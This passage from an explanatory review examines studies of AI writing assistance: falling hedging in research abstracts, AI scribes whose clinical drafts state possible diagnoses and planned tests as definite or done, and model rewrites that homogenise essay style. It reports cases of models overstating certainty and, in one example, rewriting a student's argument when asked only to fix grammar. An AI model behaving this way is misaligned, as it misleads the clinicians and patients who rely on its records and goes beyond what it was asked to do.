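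Hedging in *Science* fell by an average of about 2.2% a year. At that pace, it would have dropped by about 6% in the two and a half years between Jang and colleagues' two groups, roughly a quarter of the drop they found. The comparison is loose because *Science* covers many disciplines and Yao and colleagues used full texts and a longer word list. Hedging in machine learning may also have been falling faster than in *Science* before 2022.

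### Comparing each field with its own trend

A better method is to project a field's earlier trend forward and see whether later papers depart from it. Cokyasar (2026), in *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants*, did this with 1.8 million articles from 256 engineering journals, about two thirds of which had a usable abstract. He fitted a line to the monthly rate of hedges from January 2015 to November 2022, adjusting for seasonal patterns and the pandemic, and extended it to the end of 2025. From March 2023, hedges were 13% less common than the line predicted, and boosters such as "clearly" and "substantially" were 20% more common.

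Although the 13% is smaller than the 22.8% in machine learning, it is stronger evidence of a change after ChatGPT because it excludes the earlier trend. The rise in boosters complicates Jang and colleagues' argument that models remove caution without adding confidence. However, the "assertive" words in *SciZoom* are verbs that authors use to report results, while Cokyasar counted words that add emphasis.

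Cokyasar also counted 31 words that models tend to overuse, such as "delve" and "intricate". They were 82% more common than projected, while four control words of similar formality, including "moreover" and "holistic", were 16% less common. So a general shift towards formal prose doesn't explain the rise. But Cokyasar calls his study descriptive, because he had no comparable group of engineers without access to the tools. If the decline in hedging was already speeding up before 2022, a straight-line projection would have predicted too many hedges afterwards even if the tools had no effect.

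Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, used a similar method on the abstracts of 638,937 preprints, papers that authors post online before peer review. They measured how much the slope of each trend changed after November 2022. The unit is the standard deviation of the monthly rates before that date, so −1 means that each year the trend moved one standard deviation further below its old course. The changes for hedging were:

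| Preprints | Change in slope per year |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | −1.31 |
| Statistics | −0.98 |
| Quantitative biology | −0.56 |
| Medicine (medRxiv) | +0.81 |

The medical result is the best evidence in these studies against a uniform effect of AI drafting. Many biomedical papers showed signs of AI tools by the end of 2025, so medical researchers were not avoiding them. But a positive change in slope doesn't necessarily mean that hedges became more common, since they could have continued to fall more slowly.

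The medical baseline is also weak. The medRxiv data begin in June 2019, so the earlier trend is based on less than three and a half years, much of it during the pandemic. Cokyasar's model allowed for the pandemic months, but Hubarava and Ineichen's did not. If the pandemic temporarily changed how medical authors hedged, the projected trend could be badly wrong.

*Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) found a pronounced fall in hedging from about 2024, mostly in abstracts that a classification procedure had marked as likely AI-assisted. Hedging fell slightly in the other abstracts too, perhaps because the procedure missed some AI-assisted ones. Because the fall was concentrated in the marked abstracts, a general change in norms is less likely to explain all of it. But authors who use models may have hedged less than others even before they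 started using them.

### Human and model prose side by side

To avoid comparing different authors, Miletić and Falk had GPT-3.5, the model then behind the widely used version of ChatGPT, improve 3,000 passages from 2022 papers and compared the results with the originals. The prompts came from a survey of colleagues and students and included "Improve the following" and requests for better coherence. The improved versions had longer and more complex words, a less varied vocabulary and more adverbial clauses.

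Many of the same differences appeared between real papers from 2020–2022 and those from mid-2023 to 2024, but they were much smaller. The stylistic features explained 29% of the variation between originals and improved versions, and 5.6% between earlier and later papers. The gap makes sense if models edited only some passages in the later papers.

Twenty language-processing researchers then compared 200 of the pairs, with two judging each pair. They preferred the model's versions by 0.44 points for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and 0.12 for authenticity, on a scale where 2 was the strongest possible preference. The difference in trustworthiness was 0.08, too small to rule out chance. In interviews afterwards, five of the researchers were generally negative about AI writing, even though the ratings overall favoured it.

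Miletić and Falk did not report a measure of hedging, so we can't tell from their readers' preferences how people respond to lost hedges. Their word counts give some hints about hedging. In the improved passages, "possible" fell from 351 to 159 uses per million words and "usually" from 237 to 33. "Mainly" fell from 151 to 45, but "primarily" rose from 57 to 274, so a count of "mainly" alone would show a loss where the model had mostly swapped one word for another.

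The same thing could have happened in real papers. Between the two periods, the adjective "potential" rose from 109 to 203 uses per million words, and the phrase "may be attributed to the" became nearly four times as common. Jang and colleagues' list of hedges includes "potentially" but not "potential", so if an author changed "X may cause Y" to "X is a potential cause of Y", the count would fall by one even though the claim is about as cautious as before.

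Most direct comparisons of hedging in human and model prose use text other than research papers. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026) cites work by Herbold and colleagues, who found more epistemic constructions (wording that marks how sure the writer is) in human writing than in model writing. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people who tried to persuade quiz-takers used hedges about 40% more often than the models did. Sounding confident helps when persuading someone to choose an answer, so the models might have hedged more in a research abstract.

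Neither comparison found that models hedged more than people. But models sometimes add caution, as GPT-5.4 did when it rewrote scientific findings as news. The models in both comparisons wrote whole texts, and they may hedge differently when they edit a researcher's draft.

### What a missing hedge says about its author

Writers can remove some hedges without expressing less doubt. *The problem with overqualified research* (Oxford University Press, 2020) quotes a molecular-biology article that introduces two candidates with the phrase "Possible candidates might comprise". Deleting "might" leaves the claim just as provisional, because "possible" is still there. In a sample of about 1,000 articles, double hedges like this increased faster than single ones as authors hedged more. A model that removed only the duplicates would lower the hedge count and make the papers easier to read.

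Doubts missing from an abstract may also appear elsewhere in the paper. According to the same article, authors tend to hedge too little in abstracts because they want them to make an impact. Most of the studies of papers after 2022 counted hedges only in abstracts, so they would have missed even a long discussion of uncertainty in the rest of the paper.

Readers can infer almost nothing about a single author from the counts. Machine-learning abstracts from before ChatGPT averaged one hedge per three abstracts, so at least two thirds would have contained none of the ten words. If a 2025 abstract states flatly that a method reduces errors, the author may have written "may reduce" and accepted a model's edit. The author may equally have run enough experiments to be sure, or have always written that way. A researcher would need the draft from before any model edit to tell these cases apart, and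 published papers don't include it.

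## What happens to a clinician's doubt in an AI-drafted note?

Unlike journals, which publish only the final version of a paper, hospitals can keep both an AI draft and the note that the clinician signed. When an ambient AI scribe's draft leaves out a doubt, the clinician may restore it by adding a hedge. In the largest comparison of drafts and signed notes, clinicians added hedges to more sections than they removed them from. In interviews, several clinicians said that drafts had turned possible diagnoses into definite ones. It is harder to say how often this happens, because clinicians also lengthened the passages they edited, and longer passages contain more hedges.

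### From speech to signature

Suppose a doctor thinks a herniated disc, which can press on a nerve in the spine, may be causing a patient's leg pain, and she orders a scan to find out. Her AI scribe records the visit on a phone and leaves small talk out of the note, as is usual according to KFF Health News.

An AI-drafted note may leave out a doctor's doubt if she only implied it. She might tell the patient, "This looks like a slipped disc, so let's get a scan," without saying that she wants the scan because she isn't sure. For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians who used an AI scribe. One said that the draft gives a diagnosis as confirmed unless they state explicitly that the tests are meant to confirm it.

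Next, speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), an account from a cardiology clinic, describes a transcript in which the heart drug nebivolol became the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". A doctor would notice that error, but she could easily overlook a missing "possibly", because the sentence would still make sense without it. How often transcripts lose hedges seems to be unknown.

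A language model then drafts the note from the transcript. *For the record* (2026), a review of the technology, points out that a transcript should be faithful to what people said, but writing a note requires judging what is relevant and what to leave out. The clinician's hedge can disappear at this step even if the transcript is perfect. One clinician told Guo and colleagues, "I say 'possibly this'… and the AI writes it as if it's definitive."

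The layout of a note can have the same effect. Doctors often organise the assessment and plan, where they give their conclusions, by diagnosis. Some clinicians in the interviews said that drafts turned keywords from the conversation into separate diagnoses. A heading such as "Lumbar disc herniation" states a diagnosis even if the paragraph under it is tentative.

The doctor can then correct the draft, but a missing "possibly" is easy to overlook when the draft names the correct disc, leg and scan. Clinicians also complained that drafts were wordy, which gives them more text to check.

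Once the doctor signs the note, she is responsible for the statement, and later readers usually have only the note. Its wording also affects billing. HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was*, an article on a medical-coding trade site, explains the US rule. In outpatient care, coders may not code a diagnosis described as "probable" or "suspected", so they code the symptom instead. At discharge from a hospital stay, they code such a diagnosis as if it were established. If the clinic note omits "possibly" before "herniated disc", it supports a code for a diagnosis that nobody has confirmed.

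### Why clinicians put hedges back

Guo and colleagues interviewed 30 outpatient clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, in January and February 2026. Half were in primary care and half were specialists, and all used an AI scribe made by Abridge. Guo and colleagues cite 17 of them as describing routine edits to match a statement's certainty to the evidence, to reduce their liability or to avoid confusing patients.

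The evidence matters most early in an investigation, when a doctor wants the note to separate what she knows from what she is still testing. A draft that lists the herniated disc as an established problem records a diagnosis before the scan can confirm it or rule it out. US patients can often read their notes online, so they too may see a diagnosis their doctor never gave them.

Some hedges follow a convention of medical writing. A primary care clinician said they have to write that a patient's neuropathy (nerve damage) is "likely due to" diabetes rather than "is due to" diabetes, because other causes are always possible. A doctor who follows that rule will write "likely" even when she has very little doubt about the patient in front of her.

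#### Hedging as legal protection

A specialist gave the clearest example of a hedge that protects its author. They had learned early on to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus". Lupus is an immune disorder that can be hard to diagnose. If the patient turned out to have it, the hedged wording would show that the doctor had considered the disease and thought it unlikely, whereas "it's not lupus" would look like a mistake.

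This kind of hedge can also be accurate. If a doctor thinks lupus is unlikely but can't exclude it, "low suspicion for lupus" describes her opinion better than a flat denial does. Another specialist said that, for legal and billing reasons, a note should record which diagnoses the doctor considered and why she ruled any of them out. Such a note protects the doctor by showing her reasoning, which the next doctor can also use.

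A doctor who adds a hedge to a draft, as in the lupus example, isn't necessarily correcting an error. Suppose she tells the patient, "It's not lupus," and the scribe records that accurately. If she then changes it to "low suspicion for lupus", she has made the note more cautious than the conversation, and someone who saw only the draft and the final note might wrongly conclude that the scribe had dropped a hedge.

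#### How common the complaint is

The interviews can't be used to estimate how often drafts overstate certainty. Guo and colleagues recruited frequent users and clinicians who specialised in medical informatics, so people who had given up on the tool were largely missing. The interviewers also showed participants examples of edits, including some that changed how certain a diagnosis sounded, which would have prompted them to discuss such changes. Two interviewees appear to be co-authors of the paper, since their initials match. But the accounts are specific enough to show that clinicians notice the problem and have practical reasons to fix it.

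A companion study by Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, gives a rough estimate of how often edits change certainty. It classified 713 edits in 200 notes from the same health system. Only 29 (4.1%) changed the certainty of a statement, while 285 (40%) changed details of tests or procedures and 195 (27.3%) changed details of medication.

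When clinicians changed how certain a statement was, they typically made it more cautious. "Due to" became "likely due to", and "no retinal or optic nerve disease" became "no obvious retinal or optic nerve disease". The word "obvious" limits the claim to what an eye examination can show, since an examination can't rule out disease too slight to see.

In another note, the draft gave a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles. The clinician changed it to a suspected drug reaction, and the note included a negative blood test for the disease. If that result arrived after the visit, the draft may have accurately recorded what the clinician thought at the time. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not ask these clinicians why they edited the drafts, so they could not tell whether the scribe had made a mistake or the clinician had changed their mind.

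### What clinicians changed in 62,811 note sections

Zhou and colleagues looked for the same kind of edit on a much larger scale. The three papers share several authors and draw on clinicians from the same university system, so this study is not an independent check on the other two. It does cover two competing scribes, which the researchers call Vendor A and Vendor B.

The study kept 62,811 of 98,311 pairs of draft and final sections, after removing those with an empty final text or no recorded specialty. A program then matched each draft sentence to the most similar sentence in the final note. It classed a sentence pair as unchanged if the similarity score was at least 97, and as replaced if it was between 75 and 97. Below 75, it treated the draft sentence as dropped and the final one as newly inserted.

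The main comparison used only the replaced sentences. Within each one, the program picked out the words that the clinician had removed and the words that had taken their place, then searched both for 536 hedging terms. The results for each section were:

| Hedging terms in the replaced text | Sections | Share of all sections |
|---|---|---|
| None before or after editing | 52,920 | 84.25% |
| Both before and after | 1,953 | 3.11% |
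| Only before | 3,135 | 4.99% |
| Only after | 4,803 | 7.65% |

Clinicians added a hedge where the replaced text had none in 4,803 sections and removed every hedge from the replaced text in 3,135, a ratio of about three to two. The first row is large mostly because little text qualified for the comparison. The 62,811 sections contained only 52,542 replaced sentences, so many sections had none.

Chance alone would almost never produce a gap as wide as 4,803 to 3,135. But the statistical test treats every section as independent, and one clinician may have written hundreds of them. A few doctors who habitually type "likely" could account for some of the difference.

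Zhou and colleagues also scored the direction of each change. Three reviewers had labelled every term on the list as +1 if it made a statement less certain, −1 if it made it more certain and 0 if it did neither. A section's score was the total for added terms minus the total for removed terms. By this measure, 3,440 sections became less certain, 2,516 became more certain and 612 had hedging edits that cancelled out.

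Clinicians made roughly three sections more definite for every four they made more tentative. AI scribes may often write more cautiously than the doctor wants. A doctor may also have received a test result before she edited the draft, or removed the word "possible" so that the note would support a diagnosis code.

#### More hedges in longer text

The number of hedges in the replaced text rose from 6,990 to 10,381, an increase of 49%. But the text itself grew by 43%. Multiplying the average length of the replaced text by the number of sections gives the total number of words, and from that the rate of hedging:

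| | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Average words of replaced text per section | 3.8 | 5.45 |
| Total words (average × 62,811) | about 238,700 | about 342,300 |
| Hedging terms | 6,990 | 10,381 |
| Hedging terms per 100 words | 2.9 | 3.0 |

If hedges had grown only in proportion to the text, there would have been about 10,000 after editing, so the added length could explain roughly nine in ten of the extra hedges. In the 9,891 sections that contained all the hedges, the rate of hedging fell slightly, from 5.5 to 5.3 per 100 words.

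The sentences that clinicians inserted contained 77,981 of the listed hedging terms in about 2.5 million words, or 3.1 per 100, which is similar to the rate in the scribe-written passages they replaced. If scribes routinely stripped hedges from their drafts, we might expect a wider gap, though the new sentences often covered different matters.

The rate of hedges per 100 words is also flawed, because it falls whenever a clinician adds plain facts. For example, the draft "likely viral infection" has one hedge in three words. If the clinician extends it to "likely viral infection, no fever, lungs clear, advised rest and fluids", it has one hedge in 11 words. The rate has dropped by nearly three quarters, although the diagnosis is just as uncertain.

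The total number of hedges is therefore weak evidence that clinicians changed the certainty of the drafts, though they may still have changed it. A better test would compare each claim in the draft with the same claim in the signed note, as Belem and colleagues did with their paraphrases.

#### A word list that counts "or" and "if"

The direction scores have a related problem, because 386 of the 536 terms on the list signal uncertainty, while only 46 signal certainty and 104 are neutral. A clinician who adds a few lines of ordinary text is much more likely to use an uncertainty term than a certainty term. Since the edited passages grew longer, the scores would have shifted towards uncertainty even if no diagnosis had become more doubtful.

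Many of the listed terms also have uses unrelated to doubt. "Or" and "if", for example, appear in instructions such as "take one or two tablets" and "return if the fever gets worse". Zhou and colleagues published the ten most common swaps between listed terms. These cover 290 cases, 199 of which involve "or" or "if". In 45 cases "or" became "if", a change that is almost no evidence of how sure the clinician was.

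The most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly", is better evidence. Clinicians made it 71 times, and changed "likely" to "possible" another 20 times. Neither reverse swap was among the ten most common, so each happened at most 19 times. When clinicians replaced one of these words with another, they mostly chose the weaker one.

In these 91 cases, the draft contained a hedge that was stronger than the clinician wanted in the final note. A count of missing hedges would not detect this difference, and the direction score probably didn't either. The reviewers labelled "likely" as an uncertainty term, so replacing it with another such term should give a score of zero. The score therefore misses the clearest example of doubt in the data, even though it counts a stray "if" as doubt.

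Such edits are rare, at about one for every 690 sections. This figure is a minimum, because clinicians can weaken a claim in many other ways, but it doesn't support the idea that scribes overstate most diagnoses.

#### Differences between scribes and specialties

Among sections with a hedging edit, the edits leaned towards uncertainty with both scribes, with an average score of 0.20 for Vendor A and 0.34 for Vendor B. Vendor B's drafts may have been more overconfident, but specialties may also have preferred different scribes, and Zhou and colleagues did not adjust for that. The length and word-list problems apply to both scores.

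Primary care and specialist notes shifted towards uncertainty by nearly the same average amount (0.24 and 0.21), but individual specialties varied much more. Dermatologists moved their notes furthest towards uncertainty (0.49), while urologists (−0.14) and endocrinologists (−0.26) moved theirs towards certainty. One possible reason, which nobody has tested, is that endocrinologists can often settle a question with a hormone test, while dermatologists may have to judge a rash by eye. The variation suggests that a general instruction to add more hedges would make some specialists' notes worse.

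#### What the paired notes leave out

Zhou and colleagues had both versions of each note but no recording of the visit, so they couldn't tell whether the clinician had said an added "likely" aloud. She may instead have said something definite and become less sure later.

The study also can't detect errors that clinicians missed. If a doctor says "possibly a herniated disc", the draft omits "possibly" and she signs it without noticing, the draft and the signed note match, so the program classes the sentence as unchanged. Other doctors then read the diagnosis without her doubt. A rise in hedges during editing could mean that drafts are overconfident, but a small rise could also mean that clinicians don't catch much of the overconfidence.

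The added word doesn't show whether the doctor had a real doubt or only wanted protection from a lawsuit. Nobody has asked the doctors who wrote these 62,811 sections which motive applied.

The main comparison also leaves out heavily rewritten sentences, because the program counts the old version as dropped and the new version as inserted. Zhou and colleagues did not compare the hedges in dropped and inserted sentences, so we don't know whether heavy rewriting made notes more tentative overall.

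The study also didn't include drafts written by people for comparison. Doctors sometimes edit notes by human scribes or junior colleagues, and they may add as many hedges to those. If so, the edits would be better evidence of how senior clinicians like their notes to sound than of how language models write.

### Checking scribes' notes against the conversation

To check directly whether a note has lost a clinician's doubt, researchers need a record of what people said. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had transcripts of 142 consultations, which they put through three commercial scribes to produce 565 notes. The consultations were recordings of British doctors with actors, simulated American visits and 40 that the researchers wrote themselves, so none involved a real patient.

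Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 searched each note for errors, and 5,898 suspected errors were important enough for a second check. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each read the note and the transcript and tried to refute the suspected error, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings, with at least one in 31.3% of the notes. One author, a doctor, upheld 20 of the 21 findings in a random sample of these, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another.

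One class of error was "plans or possibilities written as done or definite", which covers overstated certainty. The search produced 552 suspected cases, of which 25 (4.5%) survived. This was the lowest survival rate of any class, compared with 32.2% for wrong doses and measurements.

The low rate reflects the rules of the review as well as the quality of the notes. The two reviewing models had instructions to reject a finding if there was any defensible reason to. A dose either matches the transcript or doesn't, but a reviewer can nearly always defend "has" where a doctor said "probably has" by arguing that the context made it clear.

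To measure how much the instructions mattered, Fox and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 a sample of 1,295 suspected errors again, this time asking whether a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected. The share it accepted rose from 9.3% to 79%, and it accepted at least 63% in every class with enough cases to compare. If the sample was typical, it would have accepted well over 300 of the 552 suspected certainty errors under the looser rule, compared with 25 under the strict one.

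Which number to use depends on whether the aim is to count errors that nobody could defend or wording that a careful doctor would change. The second, looser standard is probably more relevant for a hospital that wants to know whether its notes record doubts faithfully.

#### What the errors looked like

When the researchers grouped the surviving findings by similarity, two groups involved notes that recorded plans as facts. In 32 findings, the note recorded a planned test as done. For example, one patient still had to book an electrocardiogram, but the note listed it as performed that day. In another 14, the note recorded options as orders, as when a doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics and the note listed both as prescribed. Claude Opus 5 graded 44 of these 46 as critical, meaning that they could plausibly change a patient's care.

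These errors concern plans more than diagnoses, but the mechanism is similar to dropping the word "possibly" from a diagnosis. The next doctor may look for an electrocardiogram result that doesn't exist, or assume somebody has already checked it.

Other notes didn't show that evidence was missing. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin to people who may be having a heart attack, so the false entry could have led them to withhold it. The uncertainty here came from the recording rather than from a clinician's hedge, and the scribe should have marked the answer as unclear.

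Notes could also make a statement sound better supported without changing any hedge. After telephone consultations, two of the scribes sometimes recorded a patient's description of symptoms as physical examination findings. Changing "the patient says the rash is red" to "the rash is red" removes no hedge, but it implies that a clinician looked at the rash.

Some notes left out the diagnosis as well as the doctor's doubt about it. In one consultation, a doctor told the patient that the symptoms seemed to suggest gastroenteritis, an infection of the gut. The note included the advice based on this diagnosis but not the diagnosis itself. All 53 findings of this type came from the same scribe, across 22 consultations. Adding "possibly" to these notes wouldn't restore the doubt, because the diagnosis it would qualify is missing.

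#### How far the results reach

Fox and colleagues examined drafts before any clinician had edited them, so their counts don't show how many errors would end up in a signed note. They had no doctor-written notes from the same consultations for comparison, and doctors leave out hedges too. The 618 findings include repeats, and the researchers estimate that they represent about 265 separate errors. The researchers' company builds tools for evaluating AI, which gives them a commercial interest in the subject, but they used none of its products in the study and released their prompts and findings.

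The search also had a dedicated pass for possibilities that became definite but none for definite statements that became doubtful. A general pass could have picked up the second kind of error, but we can't tell from the study which kind is more common. Zhou and colleagues recorded edits that made three sections more definite for every four they made less definite, which suggests that the second kind is worth searching for too.

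Other studies of scribe errors would mostly have missed cases where a draft dropped the clinician's hedge. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), physicians rated 356 drafts for four types of error: accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations and bias. A draft that changes "possibly a herniated disc" to "herniated disc" doesn't clearly belong to any of these types. One physician might call it an omission, another might call it a hallucination, and a third might not report it.

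Overstated certainty did not stand out in comments from users either. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, sorted 467 comments that physicians had submitted about a scribe over 50,123 visits. The largest group of safety concerns was about medication, and no group was about lost doubts. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare, because 415 of the 470 physicians never submitted a comment. Dai and colleagues also point out that physicians may correct an error without reporting it. A doctor who has typed "likely" back into a sentence has little reason to write to the vendor.

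## Does AI drafting make different writers' texts alike?

Researchers who compare many texts find that language models usually make writing styles more alike when they rewrite people's work. The evidence that models also narrow what people report or argue is weaker and more mixed. A doctor who edits an AI scribe's draft can put back a missing "likely", but she can't tell from her own note whether her colleagues' notes now read like hers. In clinical notes, some similarity may help the next reader.

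### How researchers measure sameness

The simplest method is to score each text on a feature of style and check how widely the scores spread. Suppose three writers score 2, 5 and 8 for vocabulary richness. A model rewrites their texts, and the new scores are 4, 5 and 6. The average is still 5, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) has fallen from 6 to about 0.67.

Embeddings allow a comparison of whole texts. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and compare texts a and b by the angle between their arrows:

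cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|).

The similarity score is 1 when two texts' embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. If the average score between different writers' texts rises after a model edits them, the texts have become more alike. But an embedding reflects both style and content, so the rise doesn't show whether style, content or both converged.

Researchers can also test how much a text reveals about its author. They train a program on original texts to predict the writers' age, gender or political party, then run it on the rewritten versions. If its predictions are less accurate, the rewriting has removed or changed the patterns it used.

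These measures can give different results. If a model made every text more formal by the same amount, the spread of formality would not change. But a program that had learned to associate formal writing with older people would classify almost everyone as old.

### Rewriting narrows the range of styles

The largest study of rewriting and style appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. According to its press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Zhivar Sourati and co-authors drew on over 880,000 texts, including political speeches, research papers, news articles and Reddit stories. When three models rewrote thousands of texts, the variation in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%.

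*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the complexity score, which is the average of five features of a text. Four concern vocabulary, such as the share of words that are distinct and the number that occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words in a sentence.

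The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer-science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. They told each model either to rephrase the text or to rewrite it with the best syntax and grammar. The table gives the percentage change in the variance of the complexity scores, calculated from their figures.

| Model | Abstracts, rephrase | Abstracts, grammar | Stories, rephrase | Stories, grammar |
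|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −22 | −21 | −31 | −25 |
| Gemini Pro | −21 | −18 | −16 | −24 |
| Llama 3 70B | −29 | +23 | −51 | −24 |

The variance fell by a statistically significant amount in 10 of the 12 cases. It also fell in the stories that Gemini Pro rephrased, but not significantly, and it rose in the abstracts that Llama 3 corrected for grammar.

Variance is calculated from squared distances, so a 50% cut in variance brings a typical text only about 29% closer to the average, and a 21% cut only about 11%. Most of the differences in complexity between writers therefore remained. Several of the vocabulary features also depend on text length, so rewrites of similar length could score as more alike even if their word choices had not converged.

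The effect also varied with the kind of text, the model and the prompt. Rephrasing by Gemini Pro cut the variance by 58% in speeches from the US Congress. In 2,348 stream-of-consciousness essays, Gemini Pro cut it by 26% or 41%, depending on the prompt, but GPT-3.5 left it almost unchanged.

GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, Gemini Pro from 2023 and Llama 3 from 2024, and their developers had replaced them several times before the article came out. So we can't infer from the results how much current models narrow the range of styles.

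#### What "the same meaning" covers

The original and the rewrite had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in 87% of cases, which Sourati and colleagues take as a sign that the models kept the meaning. Four people also compared 20 Reddit stories with the models' rewrites and gave an average rating of 2.97, on a scale where 3 meant only minor differences in the information.

Smaller changes of meaning could still go undetected. In one story, a prisoner's leather straps squeak "when I tired fighting my way out", where the author probably meant "tried". In the grammar prompt's rewrite, the prisoner "tiredly fought" against the straps, so a typing error became a new fact about the character. The two passages are still very similar overall. A rewrite that changed "may be present" to "are present" in a long report would probably also score above 0.95 for similarity.

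#### Trends in published writing

The models rewrote only a small share of the 880,000 texts. Most of the rest came from Reddit, a local news site and an archive of research papers, and Sourati and colleagues used them to track how variation in the complexity of real writing changed from 2018 onwards. In research abstracts, this variation was already shrinking before ChatGPT's release and shrank faster afterwards. It also shrank after the release in Reddit stories and local news.

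The researchers then tested whether growth in the share of AI-written text predicted falls in the spread one to 20 months later. For abstracts, the results were significant at delays of five to eight months. For Reddit, only the result at 14 months was significant, and chance alone would produce an average of one significant result in 20. For local news, no result was significant. The controlled rewrites are therefore much better evidence than these trends that models narrow style.

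### Clues about the author

Sourati and colleagues also tested how well programs could guess authors' traits before and after rewriting. The table shows some of the average scores on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
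| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |

Rewriting removed around 40% of the programs' advantage over guessing for gender, party and personality. It removed about 85% for age group, although the programs had not been good at predicting age even before the rewriting.

After the models rewrote the texts, the programs more often mistook women for men, Republicans for Democrats and younger people for older ones than the reverse. This suggests that the models moved the texts towards one way of writing instead of changing them at random.

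Rewriting may have changed some of the clues without removing them. The programs were trained only on unedited texts, so a program trained on rewritten texts might have detected clues that they missed. Some of the original clues also survived. Although the link between extraversion and pronouns weakened, people high in neuroticism still used more words for negative emotions.

### How models and students revised the same essays

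Some loss of variety might be normal in any rewriting, since people also tidy their prose when they revise. To check this, *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT. An expert had commented on each draft, and the student had then revised it. Abdulhai and colleagues gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

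The researchers computed an embedding for every draft and revision, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions, and drew an arrow from each draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions. Those for the models' revisions were longer, mostly pointed the same way, and ended in a region where no student's essay had been. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku least.

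The parallel arrows show that the three models shared a tendency that the students lacked. Because embeddings mix style with content, that tendency could be largely towards formal prose. The arrows don't prove that the essays ended up closer together. If a model moved every essay the same distance in the same direction, the essays would be as far apart as before.

Abdulhai and colleagues also counted parts of speech. When asked for a general revision, the models used 40% to 60% fewer pronouns and 57% to 90% more adjectives than the students' drafts. Even when asked for only minimal edits, they used 31% to 56% fewer pronouns and 40% to 87% more adjectives. The students' own revisions typically changed the use of each part of speech by less than 5%.

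The expert's comments can't be the main cause of these changes, because the models changed the essays even more without them. The comments may explain some of the changes, though, because the expert sometimes asked for new evidence or reasoning, which conflicts with an instruction to edit as little as possible.

In one example, Claude Haiku was instructed to correct the grammar in a student's text but also changed the argument. The student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars", because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" and reversed the comparison, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which contradicts the conclusion.

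#### Did the models remove personal experience?

The pronoun count includes "it" and "they" as well as "I", so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean fewer personal stories. For example, replacing "it" with "the technology" lowers the count without removing anything personal.

Abdulhai and colleagues report that people argued from personal experience more often than models did, while models relied more on logic and statistics. According to the paper's text, this result comes from the 86 essays, but according to the chart's caption, it comes from a separate experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot. Neither gives a figure for minimal edits. The study therefore shows that minimal edits made the prose less personal in its grammar, but not that they removed arguments from personal experience.

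Models did remove individual touches when given broader instructions. One student wrote that a self-driving car might sound like something from *Back to the Future*. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to expand the essay, dropped the film and wrote instead about "futuristic fiction" becoming "a tangible reality", wording that could have appeared in many other students' essays.

Abdulhai and colleagues also say that the edits moved essays towards supporting self-driving cars. They base this on reading examples and don't report how many essays changed sides.

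#### Some features converge and others spread out

A larger set of essays gives a more mixed result. For *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini rewrite 1,375 student essays on car-free cities or the US Electoral College. They used three prompts: one to improve the essay, one to strengthen its argument with counterarguments, and one to rewrite it in the model's own way. A related model, GPT-5, then scored every version.

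Scores for cohesion, meaning how well the parts of an essay connect, became far more alike, with variance falling by 68% to 78%. When the prompt simply asked the model to improve the essay, the least cohesive third rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 out of 5, nearly matching the most cohesive third, which rose from 3.49 to 4.12. That is a large improvement for a student who struggles to connect paragraphs, and GPT-5's ratings of overall quality rose too.

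Essays were scored on how many viewpoints they considered, and the variance of these scores rose by between 4% and 46%. This may be partly because the original essays averaged only 1.62 out of 5, which left little room for variation. The score also doesn't measure whether an essay's viewpoints differ from those in other essays. If the model added the same counterargument to half of the essays, the scores would spread out even though the essays had become more alike.

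The prompt affected whether the essays became more or less alike in depth of argument. The variance roughly halved when the model was asked to improve or rewrite the essays, but rose by 89% when it was asked to strengthen the argument. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenisation depends on how people use AI and is not inherent to it. Their results for cohesion fit that conclusion less well, because the essays became more alike in cohesion under all three prompts.

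GPT-5 assigned all these scores, and it was grading essays from a closely related model. It may give about 4 for cohesion to any essay with clear transitions and miss differences that a teacher would notice.

### Whose style the texts move towards

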